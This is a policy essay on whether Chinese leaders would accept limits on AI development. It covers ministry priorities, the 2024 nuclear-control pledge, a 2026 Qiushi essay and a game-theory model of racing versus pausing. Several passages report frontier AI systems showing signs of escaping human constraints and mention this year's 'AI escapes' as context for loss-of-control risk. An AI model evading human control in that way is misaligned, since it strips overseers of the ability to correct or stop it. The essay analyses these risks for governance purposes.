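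But such researchers have little power. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) divides the stronger ministries into those that want control over information and those that want AI adopted quickly. The first group includes the Ministry of State Security, whose minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks in September 2026. Chen began with the risk of hostile forces using fake videos to stir up unrest, and he wanted stronger Party leadership, not slower development. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of censorship.

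Kyle Chan thinks Chinese officials will take AI risks seriously when they see them as a danger to China, as they did with climate change (*How China became climate-pilled*, 2026). For years China resisted foreign demands to cut emissions, and some Chinese commentators called them a conspiracy to slow the country's growth. A turning point came in 2006, when twelve government agencies finished a four-year study showing that warming already threatened China's food supply.

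The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 fits this. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how Chinese officials were first skeptical of the model, then worried that American companies could develop such tools and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gives Beijing a reason to discuss hacking, but a weaker reason to accept a limit on its own training runs, because it could just as easily conclude that it needs a similar model.

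### A nuclear pledge and a sentence in *Qiushi*

The clearest commitment so far came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials and experts had done the preparatory work, and no mass movement had called for the commitment. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had held unofficial meetings on military AI since 2019, though it is hard to say how much those meetings contributed.

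The pledge is narrow and requires no inspections, and neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It shows that Chinese leaders will make a public promise about AI when the danger is obvious and they give up almost nothing by keeping it. For now, a cap on training meets neither condition.

Two years later, on November 16, 2026, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a stronger warning about AI itself. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion," AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

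*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called the journal's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that this language may reflect only the journal's view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

The rest of the essay is less useful to campaigners. It attacks export controls, does not call for slowing down, and recommends that countries build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Still, officials who want to raise the danger of losing control can now cite a Party journal.

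*Qiushi* published the essay three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may have been partly a signal to Washington. Western warnings may also have influenced it, since Chinese state media had reported them in September (translated in Cowhig 2026). But the year's AI escapes could have prompted the same sentence without any campaign.

### What polls of Chinese people measure

Chinese people seem more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban, educated and wealthy than the country's population. The question was about products, and someone who likes a translation app may still fear superintelligence. Respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that the government promotes.

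So the survey doesn't show that Chinese people oppose a treaty. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the obstacle better, reporting that many in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western. Even if public opinion changed, its effect would depend mainly on what leaders thought it meant for stability.

### When would a pause serve both governments?

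If outsiders can't force Chinese leaders to accept a limit, the leaders have to want one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when they would want one. In its model, two countries each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both.

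The main variable is *C*, the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the benefit of winning safely. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. A country whose rival is pausing should also pause if

*C* ≥ 5.18 × *W* × *q* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything), and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. The figure 5.18 comes from the 15 percent risk and one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty. The table applies the formula to some examples.

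| Country's position | Rival's chance of winning | Pauses if *C* is at least (winner takes everything) | Pauses if *C* is at least (loser keeps 30% of the prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well ahead | 20% | 0.04 | Any cost |
| Level | 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Well behind | 80% | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The country that is behind needs to fear catastrophe far more than the leading country does before it will agree to a pause, because a pause locks in its disadvantage. If China is behind, its leaders are therefore harder to convince. A promise to share the benefits of AI would reduce how much they need to fear catastrophe before agreeing.

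Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries face the same *C*, but they stress that governments act on what they believe. Suppose the United States is well ahead, the winner takes everything, and Americans come to believe that *C* is 10 while Chinese leaders think it is 1. Under the paper's equations, the United States would pause even if China raced, and China would race. A campaign that persuaded only Americans would produce the one-sided pause that its critics fear.

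The model also supports the argument about credibility. When two evenly matched rivals both put *C* at 2, each prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but a country that pauses alone does worst. Each should therefore pause only if it is at least 79 percent confident that the other will. If both put *C* at 4, each needs to be only 31 percent confident. Greater fear reduces the trust they need, and visible public demand in the United States could provide some of that trust.

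The model treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, and its 15 percent figure is a rough estimate based on expert surveys. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper concludes that a moratorium may be closer than people assume because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. But most of its evidence is Western, including American polls, open letters and Biden's executive order. The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence about the beliefs that matter most, those of Chinese leaders, but one sentence isn't enough to show how they weigh the danger against the potential gains.

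In China, the beliefs that matter are those of a few leaders and the people they trust. Campaigners can reach them only through scientists, officials and demonstrations of the danger. Outsiders can more easily give them confidence that a rival has really paused. The NRDC did something similar in 1986, when it showed Congress that monitoring inside the Soviet Union was possible. An equivalent for AI would be a joint test, at one data center in each country, of equipment that can detect a forbidden training run.
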